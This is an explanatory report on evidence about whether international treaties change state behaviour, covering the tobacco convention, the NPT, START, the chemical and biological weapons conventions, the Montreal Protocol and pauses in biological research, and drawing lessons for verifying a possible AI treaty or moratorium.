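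In treaties outside trade and finance, the team also compared four design features that negotiators can adjust. Only enforcement mechanisms were linked to better results. These mechanisms let a court, committee or other authority impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion from the treaty's bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such link.

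However, penalties were not assigned to treaties at random. The comparison would overstate their benefit if states accept them mainly when they already intend to comply, and understate it if states insist on them mainly when they expect cheating. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal penalties, perhaps because a country can respond to a partner's higher tariff by raising its own.

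Treaties negotiated by only a few countries also tended to do better, possibly because large conferences weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. Governments may also be signing after they have already decided to change course, in which case much of the improvement around the signing would have happened anyway.

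### What happened after the tobacco treaty

The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, adopted in 2003, binds 181 countries but has no enforcement mechanism. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the convention made people smoke less, using figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries whose people together smoke more than 95 percent of the world's cigarettes.

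Smoking was already falling worldwide, so the question was whether it fell faster after the convention's adoption in 2003. The first method, an interrupted time series, checked the yearly change in cigarettes per adult for a sudden jump or a change in trend after that date. The second used data from before 2003 to estimate how smoking varied with a country's economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of human development. It then predicted how much people would have smoked after 2003 if those relationships had stayed the same.

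Neither method showed that the global decline in cigarette consumption sped up. In 2008 the average adult smoked about 150 more cigarettes than the second method predicted, but only a gap of more than 364 would have fallen outside the 95 percent prediction range. Those figures are compatible with anything from a cut of about 214 cigarettes per adult to a rise of about 514, so the convention may have had a moderate effect that the method could not detect. The global result was the same when the team measured from 1999, when negotiations began, or from the year each country became legally bound.

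By 2013, adults in high-income countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while adults in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more. Because far more people live in low- and middle-income countries, the increase there at least offset the reduction in high-income countries. That reduction is also less certain, because the interrupted time series showed no significant change for high-income countries as a group, though it did show a faster decline in Europe.

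Hoffman and colleagues suspect that as rich countries tightened their rules, tobacco companies moved their marketing and lobbying to places with weaker ones. Rising incomes in Asia could also explain much of the increase, and the study can't separate the two explanations. In Europe, countries had to adopt strict tobacco rules to join the European Union, an incentive that other regions lacked. That fits the review's finding about enforcement, although it is only one case.

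National studies show that the policies the convention recommends, such as higher taxes and bans on advertising, reduce smoking when governments carry them out, but many governments didn't. Of the four links between a rule and lower risk, adoption was nearly universal but compliance was uneven, and some of the harm may have moved elsewhere.

Defenders of the convention value it for other reasons. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* credits it with helping Uruguay defend its tobacco measures before a legal tribunal, and notes that members can add protocols on specific topics. They adopted one on illicit trade in 2012, which came into force in 2018. If amending an AI treaty also took six years, it would take four times as long as the full-speed takeoff in Gan's model.

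### How selection can make a useless treaty look good

Nearly every country joined the tobacco convention, so researchers had to compare the world before and after it. When many countries stay out of a treaty, researchers can compare members with non-members, but then the selection effect becomes a problem, and it can be large.

Suppose a treaty bans a weapon and has no effect at all. Of 140 states, 100 have little interest in the weapon, and each has a 5 percent chance of starting a programme. The other 40 are tempted, and each has a 50 percent chance. Most of the uninterested states join, but few of the tempted ones do:

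| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterested states | 80 states, 4 programmes | 20 states, 1 programme |
| Tempted states | 10 states, 5 programmes | 30 states, 15 programmes |
| All states | 90 states, 9 programmes (10%) | 50 states, 16 programmes (32%) |

Non-members are more than three times as likely as members to start a programme, even though the treaty changed nobody's behaviour. If the treaty instead halved the chance of a programme among tempted members, it would prevent 2.5 programmes. But someone who assumed that members would otherwise have behaved like non-members would conclude that it prevented about 22.

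Researchers can correct for this by comparing similar states. In the table, tempted members and tempted non-members both have a 50 percent chance, so the comparison correctly shows that the treaty had no effect. This works only if researchers can tell which states are tempted, and a state that wants a weapon has strong reason to hide that.

Selection can also make an effective treaty look ineffective. If powerful countries press the states they most suspect to join, members will be more tempted than non-members to do what the treaty bans, and the treaty will get the blame for their violations.

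### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

More than 190 countries have signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and only North Korea has withdrawn, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. It is harder to tell whether the treaty caused this restraint. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 statistical studies. Six found fewer weapons programmes among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

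Selection occurs in practice. Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, studied the 109 states that could join regional treaties creating zones free of nuclear weapons. States with military conflicts or nuclear resources, which have more reason or ability to build a bomb, were less likely to ratify. But states that expected future conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to ratify, so selection can bias results in either direction.

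Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to correct for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year, based on its observable characteristics, then matched members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

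CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that any such study can settle the matter. Some countries join because they never wanted the bomb. Others want it but join under pressure, and inspections and possible sanctions then hold them back. In a third group, a later government regrets that its country joined but stays in for fear of the attention that leaving would attract. The treaty restrains only the last two groups, but all three look the same in the data. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that only quite large hidden differences between members and non-members could reverse their result. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the treaty helped, but the sixfold figure deserves less trust.

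The data are also poor. Governments conceal when their nuclear weapons programmes begin and end. Few countries have built nuclear weapons, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's conclusion.

Other statistical studies examine why members comply. *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) finds that members are more likely to comply when the treaty has rarely been violated, so early violations could weaken compliance for a long time. *Enforcement* (2022), a chapter of the same book, finds that violators are less likely to face costly punishment if they belong to more of the agreements related to the treaty. The United States and China would be central to any AI treaty, so if a similar pattern held, the most capable AI developers would be the least likely to face costly punishment for violating it.

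### When compliance is easy

A treaty's members may keep their promises because they promised very little. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) made this argument against scholars it called the managerial school. Those scholars had observed that states usually obey treaties without much enforcement. They blamed most violations on unclear wording, weak administration or unexpected social and economic change, and recommended assistance and openness over punishment.

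Downs and colleagues compared judging treaties by how often states comply to judging two school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has cut its rehearsals can still play cleanly if it picks easier music. States choose their treaties in the same way, and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Judging a treaty therefore requires knowing its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done.

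They illustrated the point with two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff if they had no agreement. If one cheats, the other punishes it by suspending the agreement for *T* periods. Suppose that cheating brings a one-time gain *g*, the agreement is worth *b* per period, and *δ* is the value a country puts on the next period relative to the present one. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

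*g* ≤ *b* × (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ^T*).

Downs and colleagues set *δ* at 0.95. The cheat then loses 1.85 times *b* from two periods of punishment and 19 times *b* from permanent punishment. A deeper tariff cut increases both the agreement's value and the temptation to break it, but the temptation grows faster. In their model, two periods of punishment are enough to protect a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't protect a cut of more than about 37 percent.

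AI developers that already test their models before release would easily comply with a treaty requiring such tests, so near-perfect compliance would be little evidence that the treaty had any effect. A moratorium would require a much bigger change, because it would stop companies and states from doing something they badly want to do. Even if the NPT caused its own good record, most countries probably had little wish for a bomb, so that record may not show how well a moratorium would work.

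The formula may even be too optimistic for AI, since it assumes that the cheat can always be punished in the next period. A state that used a secret project to reach superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to punish. Penalties would then have to come before the project succeeded, so early detection matters more than it does for tariffs. The managerial school makes a good point here, that a high chance of discovery can itself deter cheating by reducing what the cheat expects to gain.

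### Disasters too rare to count

Averages are useful for studying outcomes that happen often, such as smoking or trade, but the main purpose of an AI treaty would be to prevent something that has never happened. Suppose a treaty were very effective and halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It would raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 50 years from about 61 percent to 78 percent. Since 50 years without a catastrophe would be the most likely outcome with or without the treaty, it would be only weak evidence that the treaty had worked.

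A meta-analysis also gives more weight to effects that researchers can measure precisely, regardless of how much is at stake. A security treaty that stopped one member from starting a nuclear war but changed nothing in most of the others would look close to useless on average, even though it would be one of the most valuable agreements ever made.

This is a fair objection to dismissing security treaties because of the Hoffman review, but it isn't evidence that the treaties work. Supporters could use it to defend any treaty against any disappointing result. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by measuring the behaviour that leads to a disaster, as Fuhrmann and Lupu did when they counted weapons programmes instead of nuclear wars. For AI, they could measure the size of training runs, how many unsafe models developers withhold, and how much effort developers put into safety.

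### Lessons for an AI treaty

The statistical evidence against treaties is strongest for those that ask governments to report on themselves and set no penalty for violations. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, but the review found no sign that transparency alone improves results. In human rights treaties, however, transparency often means that governments report on their own conduct. Inspectors who measured chip use in a data centre would produce much more reliable evidence, and the review can't show whether such inspections would work better.

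The success of trade treaties suggests that an AI treaty should give members benefits they would quickly lose by cheating, such as access to advanced chips or foreign markets. This might not restrain a government that expects AI to bring it lasting dominance. Trading partners can also retaliate against a higher tariff without much danger to outsiders, but if states answered a violation of an AI treaty by resuming the race, they would bring back the risk the treaty was meant to reduce.

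An AI treaty might have the advantage of needing fewer members. The tobacco convention needed nearly 200 governments to change the habits of more than a billion smokers, whereas only a few countries can train the most capable models. A small group could negotiate stricter terms and monitor one another more closely. But the tobacco results suggest that restricted work may move to countries outside the group, and that danger will grow as training becomes cheaper. Relations between members also matter. *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements* finds that defence agreements between two countries lead to more cooperation when both have extensive ties to the same other countries. The United States and China share few such ties in defence.

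None of these studies gives a probability that an AI treaty would succeed. The share of past treaties that worked is a poor guide, because those treaties differ so much in depth, penalties and subject. States considering limits on AI could make a future treaty easier to judge than past ones by recording large training runs and safety spending now, to provide a baseline from before the rules take effect. Hoffman and colleagues say the tobacco convention should have required its members to report national cigarette figures. They could test the convention only because researchers had first pieced those figures together.

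## Agreements on weapons and the ozone layer

Averages across many treaties don't show why a particular agreement succeeds or fails, which anyone drafting an AI treaty needs to know. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the purposes, powers, governance and violations of five security agreements to find lessons. The table answers four questions about four of those agreements and the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

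| Agreement | Could others see violations? | Who paid for compliance? | What happened to violators? | Did the dangerous activity fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | At declared sites, but often not at hidden ones | Each state, with help for civilian nuclear power as a reward | Sanctions, and in Iran's case bombing | Few states built bombs, but Iran came close |
| START treaties | Yes, until Russia stopped inspections | Each side, with American aid for Soviet dismantling | Protests and cancelled visas | Yes, steeply |
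| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mostly | States with stockpiles, some with foreign help | Syria lost its voting rights | Yes, apart from Syria and a few others |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Each state | Nothing | Not in the Soviet Union |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, by measuring the air | Rich states paid much of the cost for poorer ones | Pressure and raids on illegal factories | Yes, by about 99 percent |

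### The plan to put the atom under international control

The most ambitious proposal is missing from the table because no state had to comply with it. In early 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, a committee led by two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added penalties that no great power could veto, and offered to give up America's bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, refused to support the plan. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

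*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the scholars reviewed, blame the Baruch Plan's failure on Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviets had good reason to think so, because they would have had to stop their bomb project and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and afterwards only the Americans would have known how to build one.

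An American proposal to freeze AI at its present level could look much the same to China. In the uneven moratorium game, the laggard will keep a mutual pause only if it fears a catastrophe much more than the frontrunner does. The frontrunner would therefore probably have to offer the laggard something valuable, such as chips or access to its best models. Boudreaux and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

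Zaidi and Dafoe also see hope in the fact that a shock can make radical proposals respectable for a while. Between 1944 and 1951, serious people discussed giving up national control of a decisive weapon, an idea that would normally have sounded naive. But governments debated Baruch's plan after Hiroshima and still failed to agree.

Secrecy didn't protect the American lead either, because Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. Toby Ord concludes from this that an AI developer shouldn't postpone safety work until just before it builds a powerful system. He argues that even with wartime security, the developer's key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for that work.

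### Nuclear inspections and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It also helps members with civilian nuclear energy. The agency can't punish violators itself, but its 35-member board can report them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

An exiled opposition group, not inspectors, exposed Iran's hidden nuclear programme in 2002. The agency's inspections then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. In 2006 the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions when Iran refused to halt certain nuclear work. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear work and accept closer inspections in return for relief from sanctions.

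Inspectors confirmed that Iran complied at first, but the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped complying. By June 2025, Iran's stock of enriched uranium was nearly 50 times the deal's limit, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025). More than 440 kilograms of it had reached 60 percent purity, a short step from the 90 percent used in weapons. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the head of the IAEA estimated this could be enough for ten bombs, though he did not say Iran had built one.

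The growth of the stockpile after 2018 suggests that the deal restrained Iran while it was receiving the promised benefits, although American critics had argued that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and that Iran might still cheat in secret. If Iran's restraint depended on those benefits, an AI treaty that rewards compliance with chips or market access would last only as long as later governments were willing to keep providing them.

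In June 2025 the IAEA's board formally found Iran in non-compliance. Iran then declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined in. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants but also ended inspections there. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) found that in November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. More nuclear sites were struck in a second war, which began in February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

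Some draft AI treaties allow states to destroy a violator's data centres. Iran's case suggests that doing so could set a project back but also cause those states to lose track of what remained. Losing track would be worse with AI than with uranium, because developers can copy a trained model and move it before an attack.

The board's rules oblige it to report non-compliance, but it repeatedly put this off to give Iran more time, as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) describes. In September 2026 it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran, after a delay of 15 months, nearly as long as the full-speed takeoff in Gan's model.

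Russia and China voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council and can veto any penalty, so the Arms Control Association expected the Council to take no action (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran says the bombed sites cannot be accessed safely, and it offers inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic deal. Western governments reject the safety argument, citing the IAEA's own view (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). In November they again pressed Iran to let inspections resume and accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

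### The rise and end of START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. The first treaty, in force from 1994, let each side inspect suspicious activity at short notice and keep inspectors at certain missile factories day and night to check every vehicle large enough to hide a missile. Both sides also watched each other by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring. New START, in force from 2011, relied on periodic inspections and exchanges of data. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026).

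The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. At the start of 2026 it had about 12,187, according to *World nuclear forces* (2026) by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Treaties don't explain the whole fall, because the end of the Cold War had already reduced the reasons for keeping so many weapons. In autumn 1991, George H. W. Bush and then Mikhail Gorbachev also announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range warheads, without a treaty or inspections. This is an example of a rival copying unilateral restraint, but it happened as the rivalry was ending, not while an arms race was speeding up.

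Russia stopped New START inspections in August 2022. After the United States formally accused it of non-compliance in January 2023, Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States cancelled the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, but without inspections each had less evidence that the other was doing so. A treaty on AI between the United States and China could break down in the same way during a crisis over Taiwan, even if both were still keeping to its limits.

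New START expired on 5 February 2026. Guterres (2026) pointed out in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that, for the first time in more than half a century, nothing legally limited the two largest nuclear arsenals. President Trump wanted a new treaty instead of an extension, but the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

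Trump also wants China to join a new agreement. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has less reason to accept limits because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. The three presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no timetable and no plan for arms-control talks. Equal limits are easiest to negotiate when the parties have similar arsenals, as START's two parties roughly did.

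### Chemical weapons with inspectors, biological weapons without

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members. Its inspectors visit military sites and private chemical plants. Any member can request a surprise inspection of another, with as little as 12 hours' notice. The accused state can't refuse, but three-quarters of the convention's executive council can vote to stop the inspection. Through 2024, no member had requested one. States with chemical weapons had to pay for destroying them, though Russia and some others received foreign help. By July 2023, these states had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

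Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Although other countries removed and destroyed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, Syrian forces went on using chemical weapons. Inspectors established who had broken the rules, but this did little for the victims. Members waited until April 2021 to suspend Syria's rights under the convention, and Wasil and colleagues report that Russian vetoes blocked action in the Security Council. Inspectors could not search for any remaining chemical weapons until rebels overthrew the government in December 2024 and the new authorities allowed it.

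The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. It took effect in 1975, and by 2024 it had 187 members and a support staff of three. Members are supposed to send yearly reports on their laboratories, defence programmes and unusual disease outbreaks.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and helped to administer it while building the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme, Biopreparat, ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. It stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other members of the convention had no right to inspect the site. The West learned the programme's scale only from two senior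 scientists who defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

Nobody punished the Soviet Union for violating the Biological Weapons Convention, since it had collapsed before the violations became public. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before the convention existed, so a study that credited the convention for American restraint would make the same selection error that affects research on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

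Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. The contrast between the two conventions supports them, but it doesn't prove that inspectors would have caught Biopreparat. A laboratory can grow a dangerous stock from a small sample, whereas thousands of tonnes of nerve agent need large plants and stores. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the biological convention, partly because it said cheats could still hide work in undeclared facilities. It also worried that inspections would expose companies' secrets. AI developers could raise both objections to inspections.

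### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. Amendments soon required rich countries to phase them out almost completely by 1996 and poorer countries to do so by 2010.

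Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and together they have eliminated about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it bans. According to the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules put countries that stayed out at a disadvantage. From 1990 members could no longer import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could no longer export CFCs to them. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer trading partners. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund paid the additional costs of switching their industries to other chemicals. Rich members have since put more than $4 billion into it. China and India joined only after governments had agreed to set up the fund.

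Substitutes made phasing out CFCs much cheaper. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell the replacements. Some of those replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, so members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in 2016 to phase them down too.

A serious violation was also detected and ended under the treaty. Members had reported almost no production of the gas CFC-11 since 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues at the American atmospheric agency NOAA reported that emissions had risen by about 25 percent since 2012. A campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities raided factories,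 and global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their earlier level.

CFC-11 was easier to detect because it mixes into the air, where other countries can measure it without permission. Even so, scientists needed about six years to report the rise in emissions, and they never traced all of it. That was fast enough to protect the ozone layer, which recovers over decades, but it would be far too slow to catch a secret AI project.

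The treaty's reputation may overstate how much it contributed to this success. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country acted. In terms of the earlier inequality, continuing to use CFCs would have harmed the United States about 65 times as much as it benefited, so it had no dilemma for a treaty to solve. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries had made early cuts deeper than the treaty required, as they would have done acting only in their own interest. This argument is much weaker for the later phase-out and for poorer countries, which had other priorities and needed the money.

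### How closely AI resembles these cases

The most common objection to the nuclear analogy in the debate that Hatz reviews is that AI has many uses, while a nuclear weapon has only one. Nuclear technology has peaceful uses too, but inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched uranium, and a power station needs only a few percent. Nobody has an equivalent measure for AI, and the skills that find and repair a software flaw also help an attacker exploit it. Hickey therefore argues that governments should look for ways to make permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart. CFCs did not pose this problem, because every molecule that escaped did the same harm, whatever it had been used for.

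Treaties have regulated private industry before, so it matters less than critics suggest that private companies lead in AI, whereas states built the first nuclear weapons. Private firms made most of the world's CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol phased out, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit private plants. However, CFC makers had other products to sell, and a frontier AI developer ordered to stop training has nothing comparable. A rule that requires safer models is therefore closer to the Montreal Protocol than a moratorium is, provided that safe models can earn nearly as much as dangerous ones.

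The speed of AI progress is a stronger objection. The biological convention holds its main review conference every five years. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporting countries agree which weapons and sensitive technologies to control, needs every member's consent to change its lists. Russia has used this rule to obstruct updates, and the other members have no procedure for expelling it. The Montreal Protocol is a better model for AI. A two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most poorer members can tighten limits on substances already covered, and the change binds every member without new ratifications. Members of an AI treaty could revise compute thresholds in the same way as algorithms improve, if the leading AI powers accepted the risk of losing a vote.

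Scholars disagree most about how easily violations could be detected. Sastry and colleagues would control advanced chips as governments control uranium, because few companies can make them. But they admit that chips are harder to detect than uranium, which gives off radiation and requires special plants to enrich. A released model also has no nuclear counterpart, since anyone can copy it. Baker is more optimistic and argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties if negotiators concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods early.

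Governments also disagree about the danger. Hiroshima and the ozone hole gave them a shared idea of what they wanted to prevent, but no comparable event has settled the argument about AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) rates AI as less favourable to cooperation than successful arms control on most of eight dimensions, and gives transformative AI a higher "Tragedy Index" than climate change or nuclear weapons. It is plausible that cooperation is harder on AI, but the index is based on scores that Dasdan assigned, so its exact ranking adds little evidence.

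### Whether to learn from history at all

Hatz defends the analogy without claiming that nuclear technology and AI are alike. Researchers can take a vocabulary for deterrence and stability from nuclear history, and learn from it to avoid plans that would lock in one country's advantage. The history also makes bold proposals easier to discuss and can help researchers work out what to share. Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China found that complex safety technology is hard to pass to a rival without trust, because explaining it exposes sensitive information. If AI safety methods are tied as closely to the design of the models, a developer can't share them without revealing some of that design.

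There are also serious objections to drawing lessons from these agreements. The Cold War happened only once, so researchers can't compare it with a version in which the Baruch Plan succeeded. Hatz notes that AI is changing so quickly that the most relevant comparison may change before researchers finish studying it. The record also leaves out violations that nobody discovered. For example, a researcher who judged the Biological Weapons Convention in 1985 would have had no proof of Biopreparat.

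Studying mainly the agreements that states reached creates another bias. Suppose governments try to negotiate 20 agreements, sign five, and four of those work. Someone who studies only signed treaties will find an 80 percent success rate, but a government deciding whether to begin talks should expect a 20 percent chance of success. States also tend to sign when a ban is easy to check or when they don't much want the banned thing, and neither is obviously true of advanced AI. All five agreements that Wasil and colleagues chose had come into operation. Adding abandoned negotiations, such as the 1946 talks and the 2001 inspection scheme, would give a fairer sample.

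These cases are therefore more reliable evidence of how an agreement can fail than of how to make one succeed. Biopreparat alone proves that a state can sign a ban and secretly employ 50,000 people to break it. To show that inspections, trade measures and payments would make an AI agreement as successful as the Montreal Protocol, researchers would need many similar cases, including some where one of the three was missing.

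## Pauses and review boards in biological research

A moratorium on AI research would limit the search for new knowledge, and the closest precedents for that come from biology. Arms treaties and the Montreal Protocol mostly limit things people already know how to make. Since 1974, scientists and governments have halted, screened or banned several kinds of biological experiment. Most of these limits were voluntary or national, so they are better evidence of how researchers respond to restrictions than of how a worldwide treaty would work.

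### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a tumour virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that such bacteria might spread cancer, and the laboratory dropped the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the first safety conference, in 1973, to her plan. Another of Berg's students, John Morrow, then worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer on cloning experiments that raised both fears about safety and hopes of commercial use.

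In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would combine animal virus DNA with DNA that copies itself. The letter had no legal force, but no laboratory is known to have broken the pause. Other genetic research and commercial work continued, and Stanford applied for a patent on gene cloning that November.

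The pause was meant to last until an international conference could assess the risks. Scientists, lawyers and journalists met at Asilomar, in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that every experiment should include containment matched to its estimated risk. A low-risk experiment might need only good laboratory habits, while a riskier one might need sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. Most work could then resume, about seven months after the letter.

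The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. Institutions that took NIH money had to follow them, and still do, but private companies could choose whether to. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how EMBO, a European scientists' organisation, helped shape guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. Even so, in 1978 a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory to work with the human insulin gene, because American rules required a level of containment it could not get at home. Genentech, a new company, built the gene from chemicals, a method the strictest rules did not cover, and made human insulin first.

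Experiments soon suggested that the original fears were exaggerated. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In August 2026 it proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biological hazards. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) presents the change as a way to reduce bureaucracy for low-risk work.

The danger turned out to be small, so the pause probably didn't prevent a disaster. But it was a precaution with little downside, and it gave scientists time to design containment before thousands of laboratories took up the technique. It did nothing about secret state work. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, yet Biopreparat, the hidden Soviet weapons programme, later engineered antibiotic-resistant bacteria, work that the 1974 letter had asked everyone to postpone.

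### Making viruses more dangerous

In late 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Work that gives a pathogen new abilities is called gain-of-function research. It may help scientists prevent pandemics by recognising dangerous mutations in the wild, but a laboratory accident could start one.

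In January 2012, 39 flu researchers promised to stop such experiments for 60 days. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they waited about a year. The promise did not cover publication, and both teams' papers came out in mid-2012. Malakoff and Enserink (2013), in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, described the new conditions that followed on US funding for risky work with H5N1 and 14 other agents. Researchers then resumed their work.

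The US government imposed a broader halt in October 2014, after accidents in its own laboratories. It stopped funding gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked privately funded researchers to stop too. The funding halt stopped 21 projects, though NIH later let ten of them resume. Other countries were free to continue. The Wuhan Institute of Virology in China kept building hybrid bat coronaviruses, partly with American money, which NIH allowed because it had judged that the work fell outside the halt.

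NIH ended the halt in December 2017, when a federal panel began reviewing the riskiest proposals. Reason (2025) reports that the panel saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. Scientists may have stopped proposing reckless work, but the panel also relied on funding agencies to send it cases, so an agency that wanted to fund a project could decide that it needed no outside review. A stricter policy followed in 2024. In an article summarised by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, supporters of the policy called it the strongest in the world but wanted Congress to extend it to research without government funding.

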